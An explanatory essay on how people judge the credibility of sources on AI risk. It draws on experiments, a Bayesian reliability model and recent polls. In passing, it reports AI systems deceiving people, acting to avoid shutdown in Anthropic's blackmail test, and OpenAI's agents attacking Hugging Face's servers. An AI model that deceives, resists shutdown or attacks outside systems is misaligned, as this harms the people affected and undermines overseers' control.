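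A source can be competent without being honest. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) gives the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but has some left over to sell. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know more about its newest model than any outsider, but also have more reason to keep quiet about its faults. Chan's review *Enhancing Trust in Science* (2025) adds openness, independence and nonpartisanship to the qualities that make people trust scientists.

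People also judge a source by whether it seems to share their values. Drawing on earlier research, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, distinguish trust in a technology, which depends mainly on how well it works, from trust in its developers, which depends on their apparent intentions and values. Shared values are a reasonable guide to whether a speaker wants to mislead a listener, but not to whether the speaker understands AI.

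People also seem to find confident wording more credible. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had retold them about a hundred times. They found the retold versions more credible, even when the original was full of caveats. The retelling changed more than how confident the texts sounded, so confidence may not fully explain the result. Still, a researcher who gives a wide range for the chance of a disaster could easily seem less credible than a campaigner who gives one number.

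People rely on cues like these most when they have little time or interest. According to *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, they then follow simple rules such as trusting experts or agreeing with people they like. The source also influences people who think harder, because it can affect how they interpret the arguments. Some people may now rely on software to assess credibility. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, ran an experiment with 1,000 people and found that credibility scores from an AI system influenced their view of political news more than likes and shares did. Readers who use such scores still have to decide whether to trust the AI system.

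In the classic experiment on source credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article about whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Among the 61 students who attended all three sessions, opinions moved toward the article in a net 23.0% of cases when it came from a source that students generally trusted, and in a net 6.6% when it came from one they distrusted. The students learned the facts equally well from both.

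Four weeks after the students had read the material, trusted sources no longer had an advantage, with a net change in opinion of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with its source. If this also happens with claims about AI, people who dismiss a video because of its sponsor may partly believe it a month later.

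The students' existing opinions affected their judgment about as much as the source did. When they trusted the source and already agreed with its conclusion, they considered the conclusion justified by the facts in 72% of cases. The figure was 50% when they trusted the source but disagreed with the conclusion, 51% when they distrusted the source but agreed with the conclusion, and 37% when they neither trusted the source nor agreed.

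### Choosing between two experts

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts. The disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun about AI's dangers is a good test of this list, because both men helped invent modern AI. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Two months earlier, LeCun had told *The Wall Street Journal* that such fears were "complete B.S."

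| Kind of evidence | Hinton and LeCun |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Both have defended their views in public for years |
| Agreement from other experts | The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5%, which lies between them |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
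| Interests and biases | Hinton left Google in 2023, while LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started an AI company |
| Track record | Each has made a confident forecast about AI that failed |

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. Goldman thought that a novice watching two experts debate could still infer that one probably knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. He warned that speed and polish are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

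The two men's credentials are so similar that they help little here. The Turing Award also recognized work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, and someone can be brilliant at building these systems without being good at predicting how they will affect the world.

To illustrate how interests might bias experts, Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, because companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify caution about LeCun, who worked at Meta for years. Hinton has no comparable employer, but he is famous and has issued a warning, so he has a reputation to protect. Goldman was more worried about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit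 of exaggerating results to attract funding. Outsiders can hardly detect such biases, which could affect AI safety research as well as AI companies.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Non-experts can also check short-term forecasts about AI. In 2016 Hinton overestimated AI when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it would outperform them within five years. In 2022 LeCun underestimated it when he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Neither mistake is much evidence about extinction, because nobody can have a track record on that subject.

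These criteria give a reader some reason to doubt LeCun's near-certainty, since so many of his colleagues see a real danger, but not enough to adopt Hinton's number. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead novices from doubt to a better-justified belief. That seems right for Hinton and LeCun, but too pessimistic for disputes in which one side has an obvious vested interest, a record of failure and no relevant training.

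### A simple model of trust

Basic probability theory shows how much a listener should believe a source that may be unreliable. The model here simplifies one that Bovens and Hartmann (2002) designed for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their model also works for people.

Suppose someone claims that a new AI system can copy itself onto outside computers without permission. With probability *r* the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise the source is unreliable and makes the claim with probability *a*, whatever the facts are. If the claim is true, a listener would hear it from any reliable source and from some unreliable ones, so the probability of hearing it is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make it, and the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing the first by the second gives the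 likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report supports the claim:

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

The listener multiplies their odds by this ratio. For example, a listener might think the claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and give the source an even chance of being reliable. If *a* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The odds become 3 to 9, so the listener's belief rises to 25%.

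When a source is unreliable, its interests affect which claims it makes. It will probably make a claim that benefits it and probably won't make one that harms it.

| The source | *a* | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by making the claim | 0.9 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Has no stake in it | 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| Loses by making the claim | 0.1 | 11 | 55% |

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker benefits from being believed, but it is not worthless. A warning from a company that profits from it should still make people believe the warning slightly more than before, as long as there is some chance that the company is reliable. A statement that hurts the speaker, such as OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack, is far stronger evidence.

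Readers often can't easily tell which row of the table applies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) described AI executives' warnings as effective for fundraising but frightening to consumers, and reported that several of the executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. A listener would choose a high value of *a* when thinking of investors and a low value when thinking of customers and regulators. Much of the argument over whether such warnings are advertising is about which value to choose.

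### How one message can raise and lower trust

People also use what a source says to judge the source. In the model, the probability that the source is reliable, after a listener who gave the claim a probability of *h* has heard it, is:

*rh* / [*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose two people hear the same claim from the same source. Both think the source has an even chance of being reliable, and *a* is 0.5. They differ only in how likely they thought the claim was before they heard it.

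| | Doubtful listener | Sympathetic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, before and after | 10% → 25% | 60% → 82% |
| Trust in the source, before and after | 50% → 17% | 50% → 55% |

Both listeners now find the claim more likely, but the doubtful one has lost most of their trust in the source, while the sympathetic one has gained a little. Trust rises when *h* is greater than *a* and falls when *h* is smaller. This difference in trust also affects how the listeners judge what the source says about other subjects. If the source then makes an unrelated claim that both consider 50% likely, the doubtful listener will end up at 58% and the sympathetic one at 77%.

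A scientist who warns of extinction can lose credibility with one audience and gain it with another, even if both audiences reason correctly and began with the same opinion of scientists. This doesn't mean both are right, because one may have had poor reasons for its starting belief about the risk.

Knowing who made a claim can change how convincing people find it, and hearing the claim can change how they rate the source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 99 people rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. Reliable sources, such as a nurse giving advice about coughs, raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated sources before and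 after hearing their claims. An expected claim raised the source's rating by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one, such as a recommendation of Valium for a cough, lowered it by 1.12.

Collins and colleagues then repeated both experiments with 79 new people in each. They found the other effects again, but the drop in trust after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Madsen and colleagues did find a drop. They asked 100 people to imagine an economist who was completely certain that the British stock market would crash within six months. Participants had considered a crash 29% likely. After the economist's claim, they thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less. Their trust in the first economist recovered when two more agreed.

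#### Where the model fails

In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, unreliable sources made claims less convincing, by 0.72 points in the first group of participants and 1.73 in the second. The model doesn't predict this drop, because it treats unreliable sources as merely uninformative. People sometimes treat a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite. Someone who distrusts AI companies in this way would take a company's true statement that its AI model is dangerous as a reason to think the model is safe.

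The model can also mislead anyone who assumes that *a* is always about 0.5. The paper on *low prior probability and witness reliability* uses the example of a fair lottery. Any particular winning number is extremely unlikely, but an unreliable newspaper would be just as unlikely to pick it, so *a* is as small as *h* and reporting the number shouldn't change our trust in the newspaper. Similarly, a detailed, unusual account of an AI incident shouldn't reduce trust in its source as much as its low probability alone would suggest, unless it is the kind of story that people like to invent.

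Bovens and Hartmann also assumed that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether its claim is true. That is reasonable for most claims, but not when an AI company claims that "AI companies tell the public the truth about risk." The model can show which way a belief should move and what would move it further, but nobody knows *r* or *a* in practice, so the accuracy of its percentages depends on how well those values are guessed.

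### Why ten sources can count as one

Agreement among independent sources is strong evidence. In the model, with *r* and *a* both at 0.5, two independent sources would raise a 10% belief to 50%, and ten would raise it above 99.9%. If nine of the ten only repeat the tenth, belief should rise only to 25%, the same as for one source. An information cascade produces many opinions that repeat earlier ones in this way.

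Goldman proved more generally that an additional believer counts as evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the original source when that source is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a blogger repeats 80% of what a well-known researcher says about AI, choosing the claims that readers enjoy. The blogger disagrees with the researcher fairly often but adds no evidence, because they are equally likely to repeat true and false claims. If a second researcher checks the first one's argument for errors and accepts 90% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones, their agreement with a claim triples the odds that it is true.

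The number of people on each side of a dispute can be misleading. A smaller group whose members checked the evidence separately may deserve more trust than a larger one that follows a few leaders. Readers can ask what evidence each person examined. METR's researchers worked with OpenAI's internal data and Hugging Face investigated its own servers, so their accounts of the July attack are nearly independent.

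Bovens and Hartmann proved that a second matching report from the same instrument always adds some support for a claim, because a faulty instrument in their model gives a new random answer each time. A person who repeats an opinion usually isn't picking a new answer at random, so hearing an executive give the same warning in ten interviews should count as hearing it once.

People adjust for a shared background, at least when someone points it out. In a study by Madsen and colleagues, participants considered a crash 65% likely after three economists predicted one. The researchers then asked them to suppose that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. If the school had an excellent reputation, belief fell to 55%. If it had a bad one, belief fell to 32% and trust in the economists fell from 62% to 34%. The school's quality evidently mattered more than the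 fact that the economists shared it. In a second scenario, about whether Norway's salmon population would grow, a good school made almost no difference. News stories about AI rarely mention who trained whom, so readers can seldom make this adjustment.

### Experiments with different messengers

The most reliable way to measure a messenger's influence is to give randomly chosen groups the same message from different sources. Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) comes from such an experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each read information about AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. Zhang published the raw answers without an analysis, so the dataset doesn't yet show which source participants believed most.

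Other evidence about AI is less direct. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of tests of messages about catastrophic risk. The first message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and this account had a sizable persuasive effect. This suggests that an event can persuade people who don't trust the executives. But the news had changed between the rounds, and the new message differed in content as well as source, so the comparison can't show how much the messengers mattered.

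Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages had no clear effect on the experts' views, but each group had only about 28 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The texts differed as well as the authors, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of who wrote them.

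Experts were also hard to persuade at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, so hearing them again would have given them little new evidence. The study had 89 participants and no comparison group, and one of its authors, Nate Soares, also co-wrote the book.

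#### When people learn about a conflict of interest

The best experiments on conflicts of interest come from fields other than AI. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying how rigorous each trial was and who had funded it. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had. The doctors discounted industry trials whether they were rigorous or weak. Readers who learn that an AI company paid for a study may make the same mistake and discount careful work as heavily as careless work.

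Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), in which students read the opinions of a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued that courts should have more power, but not when he argued for less.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave listeners worse off, because it also affects the speaker. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had some students advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and paid certain advisers more if the resulting guess was high. Advisers who didn't disclose this incentive suggested about $20 on average, while those who had to disclose it suggested about $24, perhaps because they expected listeners to discount their advice or felt that disclosure had freed them to exaggerate. Listeners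 who were told about the incentive discounted the advice too little, and they earned less for accuracy than listeners who weren't told.

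## Which sources people trust on AI

Polls on trust and AI often mix up three things: where people get information, whose claims about risk they believe, and whom they would allow to build or regulate AI. The same person might hear about AI mostly through YouTube, believe a university professor's account of its dangers, and want a government agency to regulate it.

The groups people trust to build AI can differ a lot from those they trust to tell them whether it is safe. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported on an early survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. University researchers were the most trusted to build AI, at 50%, followed by the US military at 49%. That result doesn't mean half of Americans would trust the military's word on whether AI is safe.

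### The Future of Life Institute survey

Few pollsters have asked people directly whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety. The polling firm Bryson Gillette did so for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds online creators who cover AI risk. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel.

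Respondents got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news media and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, they most trusted international bodies and AI researchers at universities. Many also trusted independent technology journalists and AI researchers at nonprofits. One in five people trusted no one. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives a figure of 69% for AI researchers and international bodies together. Respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less.

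The 69% combines university researchers, nonprofit researchers and international bodies, so it gives little idea of how many people trusted each one. A fifth of people trusted nobody, so if the 69% counts everyone who chose at least one of the three groups, about one person in ten trusted only other sources.

People can rely on social media and trust professors without contradiction, because professors post there too. But campaigners, companies and strangers also post there, so someone who trusts professors may rarely hear from one.

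Bryson Gillette also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organizations third and technology companies fourth. National agencies were therefore popular as regulators, although they were not among the leading sources of guidance.

#### People who trust no one

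People who had never used AI were the most likely to trust no one for guidance, at 35%. The share was also high among those who said they knew nothing about AI (31%), Republican women (31%), people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%), conservatives (29%) and rural residents (29%).

Inexperience can't fully explain this distrust, because 26% of the people who did best on a test of what AI can do trusted no one, slightly above the average. More surprisingly, almost a third of very concerned Americans trusted none of the experts who might have prompted their concern. They may not remember where they picked it up, or they may be worried because they think nobody honest is in charge.

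#### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Bryson Gillette asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI and tested them on which of 16 things AI could already do.

| Score on the test | Share of adults | Main sources of information | Most trusted for guidance on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | Science communicators and traditional news | University AI researchers |
| Moderate (8–11 correct) | 61% | Social media and traditional news | University AI researchers and international bodies |
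| Low (0–7 correct) | 15% | Social media and traditional news | University AI researchers, nonprofit AI researchers, and AI company executives and engineers, all equally |

Low scorers were the only group that trusted people at AI companies as much as they trusted university researchers. They also named technology companies first when Bryson Gillette asked who should make decisions about advanced AI.

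People who rated their own knowledge highly resembled the low scorers. Self-described advanced or expert respondents, daily AI users and technology workers supported regulation, but they were more open than others to letting companies take part in decisions. Among self-described advanced or expert respondents, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers.

Some of these people probably overestimate what they know, but an engineer who builds AI systems may know a great deal that a 16-question test doesn't cover. The engineer's salary may also depend on the industry, and support for unrestricted development was highest, at 52%, among people who worked in AI. The survey results don't show how much is due to overconfidence, real expertise or self-interest.

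The test favored one view of AI. It counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive humans, which just under half of respondents gave, and that AI can take action to avoid being shut down, which fewer gave. Both answers are defensible, since Anthropic's blackmail test produced this kind of behavior in an artificial setting. But AI safety researchers have worked hard to publicize these findings, so scores partly reflected how much of that research respondents had come across. This may be one reason 79% of high scorers, but only 48% of low scorers, called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

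The groups also differed in age and education. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and most had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had no college degree and more than a third were under 35. These factors could explain some of the differences in trust, so the survey can't show whether learning about AI would change whom a person believes.

#### The sponsor's interest

The Future of Life Institute wants strict regulation of advanced AI, and in its summary it presents the survey as a "clear mandate" for caution. As a nonprofit that works on AI risk, it also benefits if the public trusts nonprofit researchers.

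The survey's wording may have raised respondents' trust in AI researchers. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette described its benefits and risks and told respondents that many AI researchers believe such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. If the question about trust came afterward, as it does in the firm's report, respondents had just read a text that presented AI researchers as the authorities on the subject.

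Even so, the high ranking of university researchers is believable, because pollsters without this interest have found similar results, both in Zhang and Dafoe's survey of whom people trust to build AI and in more recent polling on scientists in general. No such polling supports the good result for nonprofit researchers.

### AI scientists and other scientists

Americans trust scientists to check facts more than they trust most institutions. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, for *State of the Facts 2026*. If scientists had verified a piece of information, 49% would be extremely or very likely to consider it factual, down from 63% in September 2020. The 2026 figure was 39% for verification by an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies, 17% for the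 media, 13% for a business and 9% for an AI bot or agent.

AI scientists have a worse reputation than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a paper in *PNAS Nexus*, used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They assessed each group on five factors:

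- credibility, or whether the scientists are competent and honest
- prudence, or whether they take care not to create new problems
- unbiasedness, or whether their conclusions are free from personal and political bias
- self-correction, or whether they find and fix their own mistakes
- benefit, or whether their work helps people and the country

AI scientists had the lowest combined score of the three groups because they scored lower on one part of the prudence factor. People thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

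A scientist can be honest and accurate about a danger while helping to create it. Someone who believes Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about the technology he helped invent will probably agree that AI science has unintended consequences, and so rate AI scientists lower for prudence. The low prudence score is therefore not good evidence that people disbelieve what AI scientists say about risk. The score is compatible with the Future of Life Institute survey, which compared AI researchers with other sources on AI, such as journalists and companies, rather than with other scientists.

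*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. It also found that 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes, so many people must have expected both.

The Wisconsin team also measured how much authority each person gave to science, by combining trust in its findings, willingness to involve scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Of the people who gave it the most authority, 36.6% thought AI would be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18.0% of those who gave it the least. The two groups differed less on risk, with 48.4% of the first and 52.9% of the second thinking AI would be highly risky. General trust in science is therefore a weak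 predictor of whether a person fears AI, perhaps because scientists themselves disagree about the danger.

#### Whether views of AI scientists follow party lines

Walter and colleagues found that people's political ideology and the media they followed predicted their opinions of climate science and of science in general much better than their opinions of AI science. Ideology and the five factors also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research than in support for funding climate science or science in general. Opinions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 as the technology became more familiar, according to *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the University of Pennsylvania center behind the study. This counts against one possible explanation for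 the difference, that AI was too new for people to have settled opinions. Walter concluded that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet."

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 people twice in 2026, in February and March and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports no questions about AI scientists, so it can't directly update the study, but it does show how far the parties differed on AI itself. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. The gap was much larger on policy, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The policy gap had been about as large in the spring.

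Both rounds came before September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation put the risk of extinction in the news and President Trump called the danger a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, in a poll two weeks after Trump's posts. That gap is the same size as the one Annenberg found on regulation, but the questions differ too much to show a trend. In 2025, Eom and colleagues found that the parties agreed about AI's risks to society but differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If AI scientists do become a partisan subject, the split could start with this difference in trust.

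### AI companies, governments and the media

In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 3% trusted them a lot. The question didn't specify what the leaders would be trusted to do, so respondents could have been thinking about the leaders' honesty, judgment or power.

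The same poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger several of these leaders had warned about. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% must have distrusted them and shared the concern. Distrust of AI executives hasn't led most people to dismiss the danger. In Politico's poll that month, about half of respondents thought that executives who warn of extinction believe what they say, so many people apparently consider the executives sincere but still don't trust them.

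Distrust of companies also predates the events of September. The Future of Life Institute's summary cites a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025 in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that people were less likely than in previous years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Both questions were about companies' conduct rather than their credibility, and a person who expects a company to use AI carelessly might still believe its report of a security failure.

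Americans want their government to do more about AI but have little faith in the people who would do it. In Labow's report on the September poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republican Party, and 39% said neither could do a good job. 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet 68% of people in Annenberg's summer survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, and 15% preferred the states.

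Few people trust the government as a source of information about itself. In AP-NORC's summer 2026 survey, 11% trusted what federal agencies told them about the government a great deal or quite a bit, and 15% trusted the president that much. News organizations did better, with 27% trusting public broadcasters such as PBS and NPR, 22% national television networks, 20% national newspapers and 18% cable news. Social media and YouTube each had 12%. The survey asked about information on the government, so the figures for AI could be different. For example, an agency is an interested party when it describes itself, but it may seem more neutral when it describes a company's AI model.

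The evidence from other countries is thinner and mostly concerns the use of AI. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported on an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 British adults for Nesta, a British innovation charity. It found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector shouldn't use it. The survey is a useful measure of confidence in public services, but it doesn't show whether people would believe a minister who called AI safe.

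### Chatbots as sources

More Americans are getting information about the government from chatbots, but few trust it much. In AP-NORC's survey, 11% got such information from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. Only 7% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest figure for any of the 15 sources listed, though this was up from 3% two years earlier. Over the same period, the share who did not trust chatbots at all fell from 61% to 41%.

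Trust in chatbots does not simply follow people's feelings about AI, since a person can fear what AI will do to jobs or the environment and still find that a chatbot gives good answers. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported growing concern about AI in a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. Gallup also found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

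Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which has the same title as the September release, found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in about a year. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% to 55%. Trust in the information AI produced hardly changed, with 21% saying they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

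People who thought they knew more about AI trusted its information more. Among those who said they knew a good amount, 26% trusted it at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who knew hardly anything. Yet half of the people who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, more than in any other group. Younger people were also more trusting, with 26% of Generation Z trusting AI's information at least most of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers.

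Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. In the Wisconsin survey, 74.4% agreed that an AI system might be wrong even when it gave a definitive answer, and 53.3% had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. But 18% trusted AI too much, agreeing that it will always tell the truth if the user writes a good prompt. That belief would be particularly unhelpful to someone asking about AI risk, because a better prompt can't settle questions that are still unresolved.

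Outside the United States, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of people in the countries it surveyed used generative AI to look for information each week, more than double the previous year's share. Only 6% used it for news. ChatGPT was the most widely used AI system and the most trusted. People may trust it because it is familiar, or use it because they trust it.

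Surveys probably miss some use of AI as a source, since people don't always notice it. An AP-NORC press release (2026) reports that 15% of Americans used AI-powered search results for information every day. Those results can appear without anyone asking for them. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66% of people used AI regularly and on purpose, but about half said they didn't understand it or know when and how others were using it.

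None of these pollsters asked whether people believed what a chatbot told them about the dangers of AI. A chatbot is an unusual source on that subject because its developer has an interest in the answer.

#### How the wording changes the result

People can cite polls to show either that Americans trust AI or that they don't. YouGov (2026) found that 58% did not trust AI much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026), AP-NORC's summary of its own survey, reported that 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI chatbots or search results was reliable and factual. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% agreed that generative AI could produce reliable content.

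| What the question is about | Survey | Dates and sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | AP-NORC | July 29–August 10, 2026; 1,036 US adults | How often they get information about the government from an AI chatbot | 11% at least daily |
| Getting information | Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 US adults | Whether they have used AI to research topics they are curious about | 51% yes |
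| Believing | Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whom they trust most for guidance on AI safety | 69% AI researchers or international bodies; one in five no one |
| Believing | AP-NORC | July 29–August 10, 2026; 1,036 US adults | How much they trust a chatbot's information about the government | 7% a great deal or quite a bit |
| Believing | Torres | July 29–August 10, 2026; 1,036 US adults | How confident they are that information from AI is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very |
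| Believing | Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 US adults | How much of the time they can trust information AI generates | 21% most or almost all |
| Believing | Eom and colleagues | October 7–16, 2025; 2,519 US adults | Whether generative AI is capable of producing reliable content | 49% at least somewhat agree |
| Using or regulating AI | Labow | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 US adults | Which party they trust to do a better job handling AI | 39% neither |
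| Using or regulating AI | Horton | Published December 2025; over 2,000 UK adults | Whether they trust the public sector to use AI responsibly | 40% yes |
| Unclear | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 74% not so much or not at all |
| Unclear | YouGov | February 13–16, 2026; US adults | How much they trust AI | 58% not much or not at all |

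The four questions about believing AI produced figures from 7% to 49%, mostly because they were worded differently. A person can agree that a system is "capable of" reliable content just by thinking that it sometimes gets things right, but reporting a great deal of trust in a chatbot's account of the government requires confidence in it on a politically sensitive subject. The response options also matter, since AP-NORC's 7% excludes another 22% who had a moderate amount of trust.

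### Stated trust, behavior and reliability

People often use sources they say they don't trust. In AP-NORC's survey, social media was the most common daily source of information about the government, used by 42% of Americans, but only 12% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit. Some users who distrust it may check what they read there against a better source. Others may believe most of it but tell pollsters it is unreliable because that is the respectable answer. Researchers can't tell these groups apart from survey answers alone. They would have to observe what people do after reading a claim, or test whether its source changes their minds, as the Chinese experiment with six messengers was designed to do.

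People who report low trust in AI may still be judging it well. In Quinnipiac's March poll, almost half of respondents said they could trust AI's information "only some of the time," and the pollsters counted them among the distrustful. That answer could be well calibrated for a technology that is often right and sometimes confidently wrong. Whether it is depends on how often the AI systems these respondents use answer their questions correctly, which opinion polls don't measure.

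Trust can also change for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, according to AP-NORC's press release. Trump replaced a Democratic president during that period. Unless the two parties had different agencies in mind, at least one of them moved in the wrong direction, since the agencies can't have become both more and less reliable. If an agency published an accurate report on AI risk today, trust in it would also depend partly on the reader's party.

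Americans seem to trust university researchers more than other sources on AI safety, but these researchers don't agree with one another. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who have both been university professors, disagree about AI risk. People who trust university researchers still have to decide which of them to believe.

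## What education about AI changes

People need some ability to judge claims about AI themselves in order to choose between researchers who disagree. Education could help in three ways. It could add to people's knowledge, for example by teaching them that a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It could improve discernment, so that a reader believes the report that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and rejects the story that AI hacked the National Security Agency. It could also calibrate trust, so that people rely more on reliable sources and less on unreliable ones.

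A course can have one of these effects without the others. A student can learn how a language model works and still believe every alarming headline about one. Another may finish the course suspicious of everything, trusting all sources less without getting better at judging which ones are reliable.

### Teaching and advocacy

Teaching about AI risk is legitimate if students could use it to reach a conclusion their teacher rejects. The teacher has to show them the evidence, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack rather than a video about it, and present disagreement fairly enough that both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would recognize their own views. Students need to know who paid for the course. Teachers who discover a mistake should correct it where former students will see the correction.

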